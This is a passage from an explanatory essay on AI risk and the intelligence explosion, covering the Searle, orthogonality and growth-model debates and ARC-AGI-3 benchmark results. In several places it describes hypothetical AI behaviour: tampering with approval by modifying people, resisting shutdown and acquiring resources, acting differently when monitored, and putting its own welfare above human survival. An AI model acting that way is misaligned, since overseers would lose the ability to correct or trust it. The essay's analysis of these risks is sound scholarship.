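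In 2014 Searle applied this view to the danger of AI in a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes the central passages. Searle agreed that a computer's consciousness doesn't matter if it only has to fly airplanes or win at chess. But he argued that people who fear destruction by a malicious superintelligence must assume its malice is real, and without consciousness "there is no possibility of its being real". He also argued that computers have no motivation at all, so there is no real danger of their rising up by themselves, though he could easily imagine a person programming robots to kill everyone in sight.

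Bostrom had not predicted a machine that hates people, which is the kind of machine Searle's argument works against. In an endnote to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he was making no assumption about whether a machine could have "true intentionality", the property of being genuinely about something, which Searle denies to programs. Bostrom thought that a machine could have it, but that the question was irrelevant to his concerns. Hibbard replied that Searle "has this backwards", because the danger of AI lies in its behavior. His example was that people competing with one another might carelessly build computers that run the whole world economy. He also warned of machines that tamper with the source of approval for their actions, for instance by modifying the people who give it.

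*Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, a 2015 response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a person trapped on a life-size chessboard who is about to be crushed by a robotic knight under Deep Blue's control. That person would care which positions Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so, but would hardly care whether it is really playing chess. The response also cites a real case from 2012, when defective code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of automated trades in forty-five minutes and cost the firm $440 million. The software had no malice and efficiently did what its faulty code specified.

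The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, explained why a system without motives of its own might do more harm as it becomes better at its task. A system told to optimize a quantity that depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a system told only to minimize delivery times will choose louder engines if they save even a second, because it has no reason to limit noise. Russell added that any sufficiently capable system will try to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task.

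Searle could reply that such a system's "task" exists only in the eyes of the people who use it. He argued similarly that a computer or a temperature gauge contains information only relative to conscious minds, in an exchange in The New York Review of Books with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book he had discussed there. He may be right, but a heating system set to 20 degrees warms the room even if the setting has meaning only for people. Floridi agreed with Searle that digital systems cannot think, but drew the opposite practical lesson. He thought the pressing problem was how much people's surroundings allow such systems to achieve, given that they already outperform humans at ever more tasks "despite being no cleverer than a toaster".

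MIRI conceded that a machine might need something like human consciousness to match people at planning or at modeling other minds, since nobody knows what consciousness does for humans. If so, unconscious machines would be less capable, and the runaway might stall. But that would be a discovery about how minds work, and it does not follow from the Chinese Room, where the answers are perfect. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) takes the more common view that safety concerns don't depend on consciousness, because even an unconscious system could pose risks if it can tell when people are monitoring it and adjust its behavior.

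The other possibility concerns what machines believe about themselves. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues that provably unconscious AI would be safer. An AI that thought it was conscious might conclude that its welfare outweighed everyone else's, and that morality required it to favor machines even if that meant human extinction. An AI with good reason to think itself unconscious could not reason this way on its own behalf. This gives people a reason to care whether machines are conscious, but the danger comes from the belief, so a machine that wrongly thought it was conscious would be just as dangerous as one that was right.

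Searle's claim about motivation also bears on the runaway itself, because Chalmers counted a lack of motivation among its possible defeaters. A machine that could design a successor but wanted nothing might never do so. But Deep Blue did not need to want to win to play chess. If engineers build a program that keeps producing better designs once they start it, the process can continue without the machine wanting anything, unless people stop it.

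### Whether one kind of intelligence can be both unstoppable and single-minded

The danger must come from the goals a machine pursues if it does not come from malice. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake. His stock example is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a cautious version of the thesis, in which great skill at finding means to ends does not guarantee that a system will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. The thesis does not predict that machines will have bad goals.

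Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argued that the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, does not fit the argument in which people usually use it. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, and the conclusion is that superintelligent AI might cause human extinction. They called the first premise the singularity claim, though it is about the arrival of superintelligence, not specifically the runaway that might lead to it.

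Müller and Cannon accepted both premises, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each. The singularity claim concerns general intelligence, which for them includes the ability to reflect on goals and change them, while the orthogonality thesis concerns only instrumental intelligence. Because the word changes meaning, the premises do not combine into a valid argument.

Repairing the argument would require using one meaning of intelligence throughout. Müller and Cannon first tried general intelligence. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that this was a poor way to spend a life, so they asked why a machine that far exceeds people in every domain could not do the same. They then tried instrumental intelligence and ran into what Yampolskiy had called the singularity paradox, in which the machine has to be clever enough to outwit all of humanity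 but too stupid to have common sense.

They illustrated the difficulty with AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go far better than any human. It has a great deal of instrumental intelligence, but it threatens nobody. A chess program represents only positions and moves on an eight-by-eight board. With a thousand times more computing power, it would find better moves but still have no representation of the electricity supply, its opponent's nerves, or the fact that it is a computer.

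The AI researcher Steve Omohundro described a self-improving chess machine that realizes it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, and so begins to compete with people for resources. Müller and Cannon replied that a machine able to realize this has stepped outside the frame of the game, and that moving between narrower and wider frames is a mark of general intelligence. They compared a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

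Müller and Cannon considered it arbitrary to assume that a machine could widen its frame only as far as the argument requires. In their example, writers who warn about AI suppose that a vastly improved Go program could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and even that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet they seem to suppose that it could never think that stabbing people hurts them, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon did not conclude that AI is safe, and accepted that a powerful instrumental system could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

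The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argued that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because every kind of reasoning, including ethical reasoning, can serve some goal. He also thought that Müller and Cannon had confused two senses in which a thought can be "accessible" to a machine, since a machine may be able to consider a thought without believing it. A superintelligent Go program could certainly consider whether killing people is bad, but it would not necessarily conclude that it is. Similarly, people can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and greater intelligence makes them less likely to believe it. If "bad" means only "leads to fewer wins at Go", then the claim that killing people is bad, other things being equal, is false, and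 a very intelligent program would reject it for that reason.

Häggström then explained why a machine might reflect on its final goal and keep it. A paperclip maximizer considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would need a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would almost always mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its original goal. Writers on the subject call this goal integrity.

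It has exceptions. Häggström imagined an even more powerful machine that captures the maximizer, reads its code and offers to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor can find. The maximizer agrees to change its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

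The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a superintelligent paperclip maximizer could not see that preserving ecosystems is simply a better goal. Häggström answered that a machine that changed its goal for this reason would never have been a pure paperclip maximizer. He admitted that this reasoning is partly circular. It assumes that a superintelligent machine can have a fixed final goal of that kind, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

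The assumption would fail if three claims were all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that discovers them will act on them. Häggström called this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. Philosophers dispute each claim, and Häggström doubted that all three are true, but he thought nobody could rule it out. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, an online essay, defends something close to the Tall Order. It argues that a mind millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would act accordingly. Because of objections, however, its author is only about 50 percent confident in rejecting the orthogonality thesis.

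Even the Tall Order would not guarantee people's safety. If the objective moral truth were that the universe should contain as much pleasure as possible, a machine that acted on it might convert all available matter, including people, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Müller and Cannon likewise acknowledged some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, though they did not endorse that position.

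*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against the orthogonality thesis on biological grounds. What an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" and never existed separately from values. This is a good reason to doubt that engineers could give a finished intelligence any goal they like. But it does not show which values an intelligent system would have. Evolution gave wolves and sheep different values, and a machine that acquired its values and abilities together during training could still have values that are bad for people.

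Human beings are weaker evidence for Müller and Cannon's view than they seem. People do change their goals after reflection, but they start with many conflicting desires, and one may simply have outweighed another. Häggström suggested that people's goals are flexible because people are confused about what they want. He contrasted them with a machine that knows exactly what its final goal is, but a trained neural network may not fit that description either. Nobody writes a final goal into its weights, and it may have no single goal to protect.

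Each side is right about a different step. Müller and Cannon are right that skill within a fixed frame, however great, does not become an ability to act outside it, so making AlphaZero better at games would not produce a machine that seizes the power grid. Häggström is right that a wider frame does not by itself bring different goals. A machine also doesn't have to widen its own frame, because engineers can build it with a wide one. A language model learns from text about electricity, bribery and human feelings as well as chess, and software can let it act on what it has learned. Once a machine has a wide frame, the remaining dispute is whether anyone intelligent enough to have moral insight must be motivated by it. That question is much older than computers, and a theory of intelligence alone cannot answer it.

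The dispute is mostly about what a superintelligent machine would do, not whether a runaway could produce one. But a machine that reflects on its goals might decide not to create a successor, and Chalmers thought motivational defeaters like this were the most likely obstacle to a singularity. Goal integrity could have the same effect, because a machine that wants its current goal to prevail has a reason not to build a more powerful successor unless it can be sure the successor will share that goal.

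### Which kind of understanding Good's design premise needs

Good's step from a machine that surpasses people to one that designs better machines does not require conscious understanding, as the chip design from the Chinese Room illustrates. It also does not require general intelligence in Müller and Cannon's full sense, because a machine can design other machines without asking whether doing so is worthwhile. It may not even require much breadth, since Chalmers's version of the argument works with programming ability alone. However, a runaway in programming ability would produce superintelligence only if other abilities improved with it.

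Functional understanding is harder to do without. A designer with none, which looked up its answers in a memorized table like the one Block described, could produce only designs already in the table. Whoever compiled the table would have done the designing, and the loop would never exceed their abilities. To exceed them, a designer has to handle new cases, because a machine better than any that exists is by definition one that nobody has encountered.

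Evolution can improve a design without representing why it works, through random variation and a test for which variants do better. Chalmers noted that evolution might count as less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones, but he set it aside because he had a more direct kind of creation in mind. A machine that designed its successors by blind trial and error could in principle keep improving them, as long as it had a reliable test of which successor was better. But it would have to build and test a vast number of failures, most of which a designer that understood how a machine's parts work together could reject in advance. Repeated improvement may therefore be possible without functional understanding, but improvement that keeps getting faster probably requires it, unless trials come to need very little time and few resources.

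The designers' understanding does not have to be complete. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued against Chalmers that designing something more intelligent than a human would require complete self-knowledge and a complete theory of the mind. Chalmers replied that engineers could copy a brain by brute force and work out the theory afterwards, and that machine learning might reach intelligence in a way quite unlike humans. With machine learning, designers would need to understand how to set up and improve the learning process, but not everything it produces.

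Good's premise therefore requires a machine with enough functional understanding of machine design, or an efficient enough substitute for it, to outdo its own designers. Philosophers can identify this requirement by argument, but only experiments can show whether any actual system meets it.

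## Mathematical models of an intelligence explosion

Good argued that a runaway would happen but did not calculate how fast it would go. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff did so in 1985, and Yudkowsky made much the same calculation in the 1990s. Suppose engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and AI systems running on those computers then take over the engineers' work. Each doubling halves the time the next one takes, from two years to one year to six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take four years in total, as in the example Chalmers later used for a strict singularity.

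The roboticist Hans Moravec found that the total time can be finite even if speed does not double with each generation. If the *n*th generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the generations take 2, 1/2, 2/9, 1/8 years and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If it is only *n* times as fast, they take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 years and so on, and the sum grows without limit. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers such models instructive but lists several obstacles to them. Chipmakers have needed more and more researchers and money to keep up their pace, factories take time to produce a new generation of chips, and physics limits how fast a chip can run.

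### The standard growth equation

Most recent models use a continuous curve instead of separate generations. Let A be some measure of an AI system's capability. The standard equation for the rate at which A rises is

dA/dt = kA^r

where k sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent r sets how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. If r is 0, capability rises by the same amount every year. If r is between 0 and 1, the yearly gains get larger but the percentage growth rate falls. If r is exactly 1, the percentage rate stays constant, which is exponential growth. If r is above 1, the percentage rate itself keeps rising, and the curve reaches a vertical asymptote, a date at which capability in the model becomes infinite. This is called hyperbolic growth.

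For example, let A start at 1 and grow at an initial rate of 0.69 a year, which would double it every year if the rate stayed constant. With r = 1.5, the solution is

A(t) = 1 / (1 − 0.345t)²

and the asymptote comes after 1/(0.5 × 0.69) years, or about 2.9. The table compares this with two lower exponents and the same starting rate.

| Time | A if r = 0.5 | A if r = 1 | A if r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
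| 1 year | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 years | 2.9 | 4.0 | 10.4 |
| 2.8 years | 3.9 | 6.9 | 865 |

After one year, someone with rough measurements could hardly tell the three curves apart.

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Defenders of hyperbolic models claim only that the curve could fit well over a very large range of capability before something stops it. But hyperbolic growth can also stop early. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population. Its asymptote fell on Friday, November 13, 2026, which has now passed uneventfully (Li, Gao and colleagues, *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, 2026). The philosopher David Thorstad also uses population as a warning in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but the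 United Nations has since projected that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

### Why generation time matters

In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. Suppose instead that

dA/dt = A log A

so that the percentage growth rate is the logarithm of A. It rises without limit, but slowly. If A starts at 10, it reaches about 500 after one unit of time, 10 million or more after two, and 10²⁰ after three, yet it is finite on every date. Growth like this could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of how many colleagues they had. Kurzweil preferred this equation to hyperbolic ones because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

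Continuous equations allow only a narrow range of cases between exponential growth and a vertical asymptote, where capability becomes infinite at a finite date. The range is much wider in models that include the time it takes to build each generation of AI, since engineers have to finish one system before it can help build the next. If each generation takes at least a day, only finitely many can be completed before any given date. Each adds a finite amount of capability, so there can be no asymptote, however large the gains are.

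Ord proves that an asymptote requires generation times that shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum, and capability that eventually passes every finite level. Two examples show how much depends on the generation times. If the *n*th generation takes 1/n years and multiplies capability by 2^A, capability grows extraordinarily fast, but there is no asymptote because the generation times have no finite sum. If the *n*th generation instead takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability, there is an asymptote after about 100 years, although capability grows very slowly for almost all of that time.

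Li and colleagues reach a similar result with different equations. In their model, any fixed delay between making an improvement and using it in research prevents capability from ever becoming infinite, though capability can still grow doubly exponentially, as in the A log A case.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to fall all the way to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology might take decades, and improving the initial training of a model takes months. An AI system can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but this leaves the model itself unchanged, so Ord expects the gains to run out quickly. One path he finds plausible begins with exponential growth at the pace of human research. Growth then becomes faster than exponential while automation shortens the generation time. Once that time stops falling, growth is exponential again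 but much steeper, and it finally levels off.

Growth without an asymptote could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else about the curve, each year would bring as much progress as ten years did before.

The theorem also limits what can be inferred from measurements. Suppose a capability measure grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. This growth is faster than exponential, but it would not produce a vertical asymptote if the pattern continued. Whether a curve has such an asymptote depends on its whole future course, so data from a finite period cannot settle the question. Waiting does not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues add random timing to the standard equation and find that the uncertainty about the time left stays a constant fraction of that time, even just before the explosion.

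### Efficiency, intelligence and understanding

The equations do not specify what A measures. There is no agreed scale of intelligence, and the choice of scale can change whether growth looks linear or exponential. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard chess rating. But Elo is a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so the same improvement is roughly exponential when measured by those odds.

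Recent economic models mostly avoid this problem by measuring computational efficiency, which is how much work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power. This makes the feedback loop easy to write down. The amount of AI labor equals computing power multiplied by efficiency, so when efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers.

Ord stresses that such models describe an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labor explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. He thinks they may give a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, but no one has yet modeled that part of the process. An efficiency explosion could produce an enormous number of researchers who all fail at the same tasks, much as speeding up Vinge's dog would produce only more dog thoughts. Ord suggests that even unlimited computing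 power might not help current systems in fields where no program can grade their answers.

These equations have no term for understanding. It can affect a runaway only by changing a quantity that does appear in them, such as how much progress a given amount of research produces, how long each generation takes, or how much of the research machines can do. Suppose two AI systems are looking for a better training method. One represents why existing methods work and can predict full-scale results from a small experiment. The other has to run the full-scale experiment every time. The first system has more functional understanding, which would appear in the model as higher research productivity and a shorter generation time. Conscious understanding would matter only if it had effects of this kind.

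### Estimates of the returns to research

The most direct way to test the models is to estimate how much progress research has produced so far. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labor. The parameter λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once, and it is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The parameter β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

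If AI systems do all the research, and their effective number is proportional to A, then we can replace E with a multiple of A. The right-hand side becomes a multiple of A^(1+λ−β), so Ord's growth exponent is 1 + λ − β. Economists usually report a different quantity, the returns to research effort, λ/β, which they confusingly also call r. It is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

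The two quantities are always on the same side of 1, above it when λ is greater than β, but they need not be equal. If the returns are 1.4, the growth exponent is 1.4 when β is 1 but only 1.2 when β is 0.5.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated the returns from historical data in three subfields of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, the pair's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would be enough for progress to accelerate. But the 90 percent intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last excludes returns below 1. The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this interval is for language models, and also cites an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, at which progress would slow down.

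Chan and colleagues use the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to calculate how quickly progress might accelerate after full automation. Each time software quality doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for the efficiency of training. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine gives

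4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months,

or about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

This illustrates what the estimates imply if nothing else slows progress. In the same model, software quality becomes infinite after 19 months, only two months after the tenfold speed-up. The third doubling takes about 2.6 months and the ninth about 16 days, whereas a large training run can now take three months or more. To keep up this pace, researchers would have to either shorten training greatly or find most of their improvements without training new models from scratch.

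The value of λ, 1.40, is also surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, whereas Ord and Tadepalli both take λ to be at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way. If λ were 1 and the returns stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. That is not a large difference, but it shows that the speed depends on λ as well as on the returns.

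Chan and colleagues give several reasons why the true returns might differ from the estimates. Computing power grew rapidly during the period the data cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger computers, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labor by counting people who had published papers in each field, which misses people in neighboring fields whose ideas were useful. All the estimates concern the efficiency of training models, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends more directly on the efficiency of using them.

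### What could slow the loop

The argument for a large speed-up starts from the size of the possible workforce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of tests, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues divide the first number by the second and estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that AI systems reach expert level, which they have not yet done, and that they cost no more to run than today's systems.

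Chan and colleagues identify four kinds of friction that might keep such a workforce from producing an explosion. One is diminishing returns, which the estimates above try to measure. Another is a shortage of computing power and data. Researchers need computers to test ideas as well as to run AI systems, and a company that gained millions of AI researchers would not gain more computers for their experiments.

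The evidence on computing power is mixed. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's work suggests that if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, a runaway through software alone is impossible. More efficient algorithms would not by themselves solve this, because they would reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for training runs by the same proportion. But nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in this way. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at the largest scale, although researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and with more research they might predict more. Better functional understanding could then remove a physical constraint, because researchers would not have to run experiments whose results they could predict.

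Data could also run short. Text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can instead generate their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed. AI research may suit this approach, because an agent can change a system and measure whether it improves. Biology suits it less well, since experiments are often slow and expensive and their results noisy. An intelligence explosion might therefore raise AI's ability in programming much faster than in biology.

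Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Davidson and colleagues found that progress could still become explosive if automation advanced quickly enough in both hardware and software. This is a theoretical result, however, and researchers lack data on which tasks will be hardest to automate. Finally, some processes take time. Developers can partly avoid long training runs by repeatedly improving the same model, though it is unclear how far this can go. Chan and colleagues think the gains from automating AI research are still too small to trigger an explosion but are probably getting close.

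### Thorstad's objections to the growth assumptions

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human general intelligence. He doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude, and argues that a claim this extraordinary needs very strong evidence.

Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their design ability is relatively small, he argued, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad objected that the thesis must hold generally, while this example comes only from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He also questioned whether the difference in ability was small, since what Turing designed suggests that it was very large.

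Bostrom's version of the argument has a similar gap. In his model, the rate of progress equals the design effort applied to a system divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. Bostrom got hyperbolic growth by assuming that systems become easier to improve as they become more intelligent. One version of the model reaches a thousandfold increase after 17.9 months and infinity after 18. Thorstad (2022), in the working-paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, examined the historical evidence for this assumption. Bostrom had cited a doubling of capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but the effort was not constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by using far more labor and money.

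Thorstad sees this as part of a wider pattern in which good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the easiest discoveries would be gone no matter who had made them.

The best reply is that growth can be explosive despite diminishing returns. The equation that Chan and colleagues use already assumes that ideas become harder to find, and growth still accelerates if the workforce expands quickly enough to compensate. In Thorstad's own figures for Moore's law, effort rose 18-fold over 43 years, which is about four doublings. Chip capacity doubled every two years, or about 21 times over the same period. Capacity therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort,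 well above the threshold of one, so a large fall in research productivity need not prevent a runaway. The calculation does not show that AI research has equally high returns, because it counts money for equipment as well as labor, and because chips are not software.

Thorstad could answer that chip capacity is not intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. Ord's point about Elo weakens this objection, because a linear gain on a logarithmic scale is an exponential gain on another scale. If one measure is the logarithm of another, either both approach a finite limit or neither does. But Thorstad can still reasonably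 ask which scale matters for designing better AI, since the models do not specify it.

He also argues that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work but not the rest, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. This is a serious objection to unlimited growth, though a tenfold speed-up in AI research would still be a very large change. Davidson and a co-author (2025), in *rebooting the singularity*, therefore separate a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety.

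Both sides accept that physical limits would eventually end an intelligence explosion, and Chan and colleagues write that the returns to research must at some point fall below 1. They disagree about how much progress would come first. Ord's theorem implies that past measurements cannot establish how the loop will behave later, which makes Thorstad's demand for global evidence hard to meet but also prevents critics from using those measurements to rule out an explosion.

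### What breadth adds to the loop

Simple growth models add up researchers as though quantity could always replace quality. In such a model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. An online reader of *rebooting the singularity* raised a related objection, that human researchers bring different ideas and training to a job, while copies of an AI system are identical. A co-author replied with the example of a talented researcher called Ava. Copies of Ava could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for less and less talented ones. The reader accepted that a few copies would help, but answered that a company staffed entirely by Avas would still have her blind spots. Even without that problem, Ava is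 already good at everything the job requires, so the example doesn't show that it would help to copy a researcher who cannot do part of it.

Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into many tasks and tracks two quantities. The first, efficiency, is how much work AI systems do per unit of computing power on the tasks they can perform. The second is the share of research tasks they can perform at all. Tadepalli calls this share "capability", but "breadth" avoids confusion with the wider sense of "capability". The tasks complement one another, so even a vast amount of work on some cannot fully replace work on the others.

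Under Tadepalli's main assumptions, if AI systems could do half of the tasks, in unlimited amounts and for free, total research would rise to only about six times what the human researchers could do alone. If they could do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. The limit comes from the work humans still have to do, so making AI systems more efficient can't raise it unless they can also do more of the tasks.

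Breadth without growing efficiency cannot produce a runaway either, but for a different reason. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough computing power for the equivalent of 1,000 more. Teaching the AI systems new tasks lets the company spread that labor more evenly across tasks, but the total can never exceed the equivalent of 2,000 researchers. A runaway needs both breadth and efficiency to grow quickly enough, so the slower one determines whether it happens.

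Tadepalli estimates how fast breadth grows using time horizons measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From these horizons and data on how long research tasks take people, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only humans could still do, so three doublings would leave about 6 percent of the original amount.

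The estimated returns are 3.45 for breadth and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for a runaway. The 95 percent intervals are again wide, at 0.60 to 8.22 for breadth and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence, both conditions held in 49 percent of draws. That figure depends on the ranges chosen and on the model being right, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of draws, which is a firmer result. Better data on how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than data on all the other inputs together.

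The model omits the computing power needed for experiments, so it cannot show whether a shortage of that power would stop an intelligence explosion. It also assumes that some human work always remains, which makes it unsuitable for studying full automation.

Breadth here means breadth within AI research, which falls well short of general intelligence in Müller and Cannon's sense. But research tasks vary, and include choosing a question, interpreting an unexpected result and recognizing when an experiment has gone wrong. Functional understanding could help with all of these. Tadepalli's estimate may not account for this, because it assumes that AI systems can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. An AI system might complete a week's worth of programming but do badly at a ten-minute task such as deciding which experiment to run. If many of the remaining tasks were like that,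 breadth would grow more slowly than the time horizons suggest, and people would remain a bottleneck for longer.

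## Experiments on whether AI systems understand

A machine that outdoes its designers needs functional understanding of machine design, or an efficient substitute. Researchers have looked for functional understanding in existing AI systems by testing their behavior and by studying their internals. Behavioral tests count how often a system solves problems that are new to it. They measure capability directly and can rule out simple recall, but they do not show how the system reached its answers. In studies of internals, researchers look for representations in a network's activity, alter them, and check whether the outputs change accordingly. This can show that a representation exists and affects the outputs, though so far researchers have managed it mostly for small networks and narrow tasks.

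### Games with unknown rules

In his 1965 paper, Good suggested an early way to test a machine on unseen cases. He wrote that in ordinary chess a machine would sometimes beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, which would be "a hollow victory". He proposed shuffling White's back-rank pieces at random before each game, keeping the bishops on opposite colors, and mirroring the arrangement for Black. There are 2,880 such arrangements, or 1,440 if left-right reflections count as the same. Memorized openings would be useless, but the general principles of chess would still apply.

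A program that searches the way Deep Blue did could pass this test, even though engineers wrote its whole representation of the board. Shuffling the pieces distinguishes calculation from recall, but it doesn't test whether a system can work out a game for itself.

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a test of that harder ability, made up of 135 small computer games. The foundation's own studio designed the games to be unlike existing ones and unlike each other. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and on each turn presses a key or selects a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they draw only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things move with a purpose. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of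 them finished on first sight.

If a good human player finishes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap. Under this formula, a model that needed 100 actions where the human needed 10 would score 1 percent. Later levels count for more than early ones. The testers stop a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human, so a model that finished every level at the slowest permitted pace would score about 4 percent.

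In March 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2 percent. Slow play alone cannot produce scores that low, so the models must have left most of the test unfinished.

The foundation also tested models with a harness, software that surrounds a model and manages its work. Researchers built harnesses after studying three of the games, and the foundation then tested them on others. On a variant of one game, a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent. On another game, the score was 0 with or without it. The harness supplied a strategy that happened to suit some games, so the high score partly reflected its designers' understanding.

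Models improved quickly over the following months. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). By then scores depended heavily on how a model kept track of a long game, and ARC Prize now reports results for two setups. In the standard setup, every model uses the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup uses the developer's memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long conversations.

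ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100 percent on the adapted setup in November 2026. The setup can make a large difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, scored 99.9 percent on the adapted setup but 62.7 percent on the standard one.

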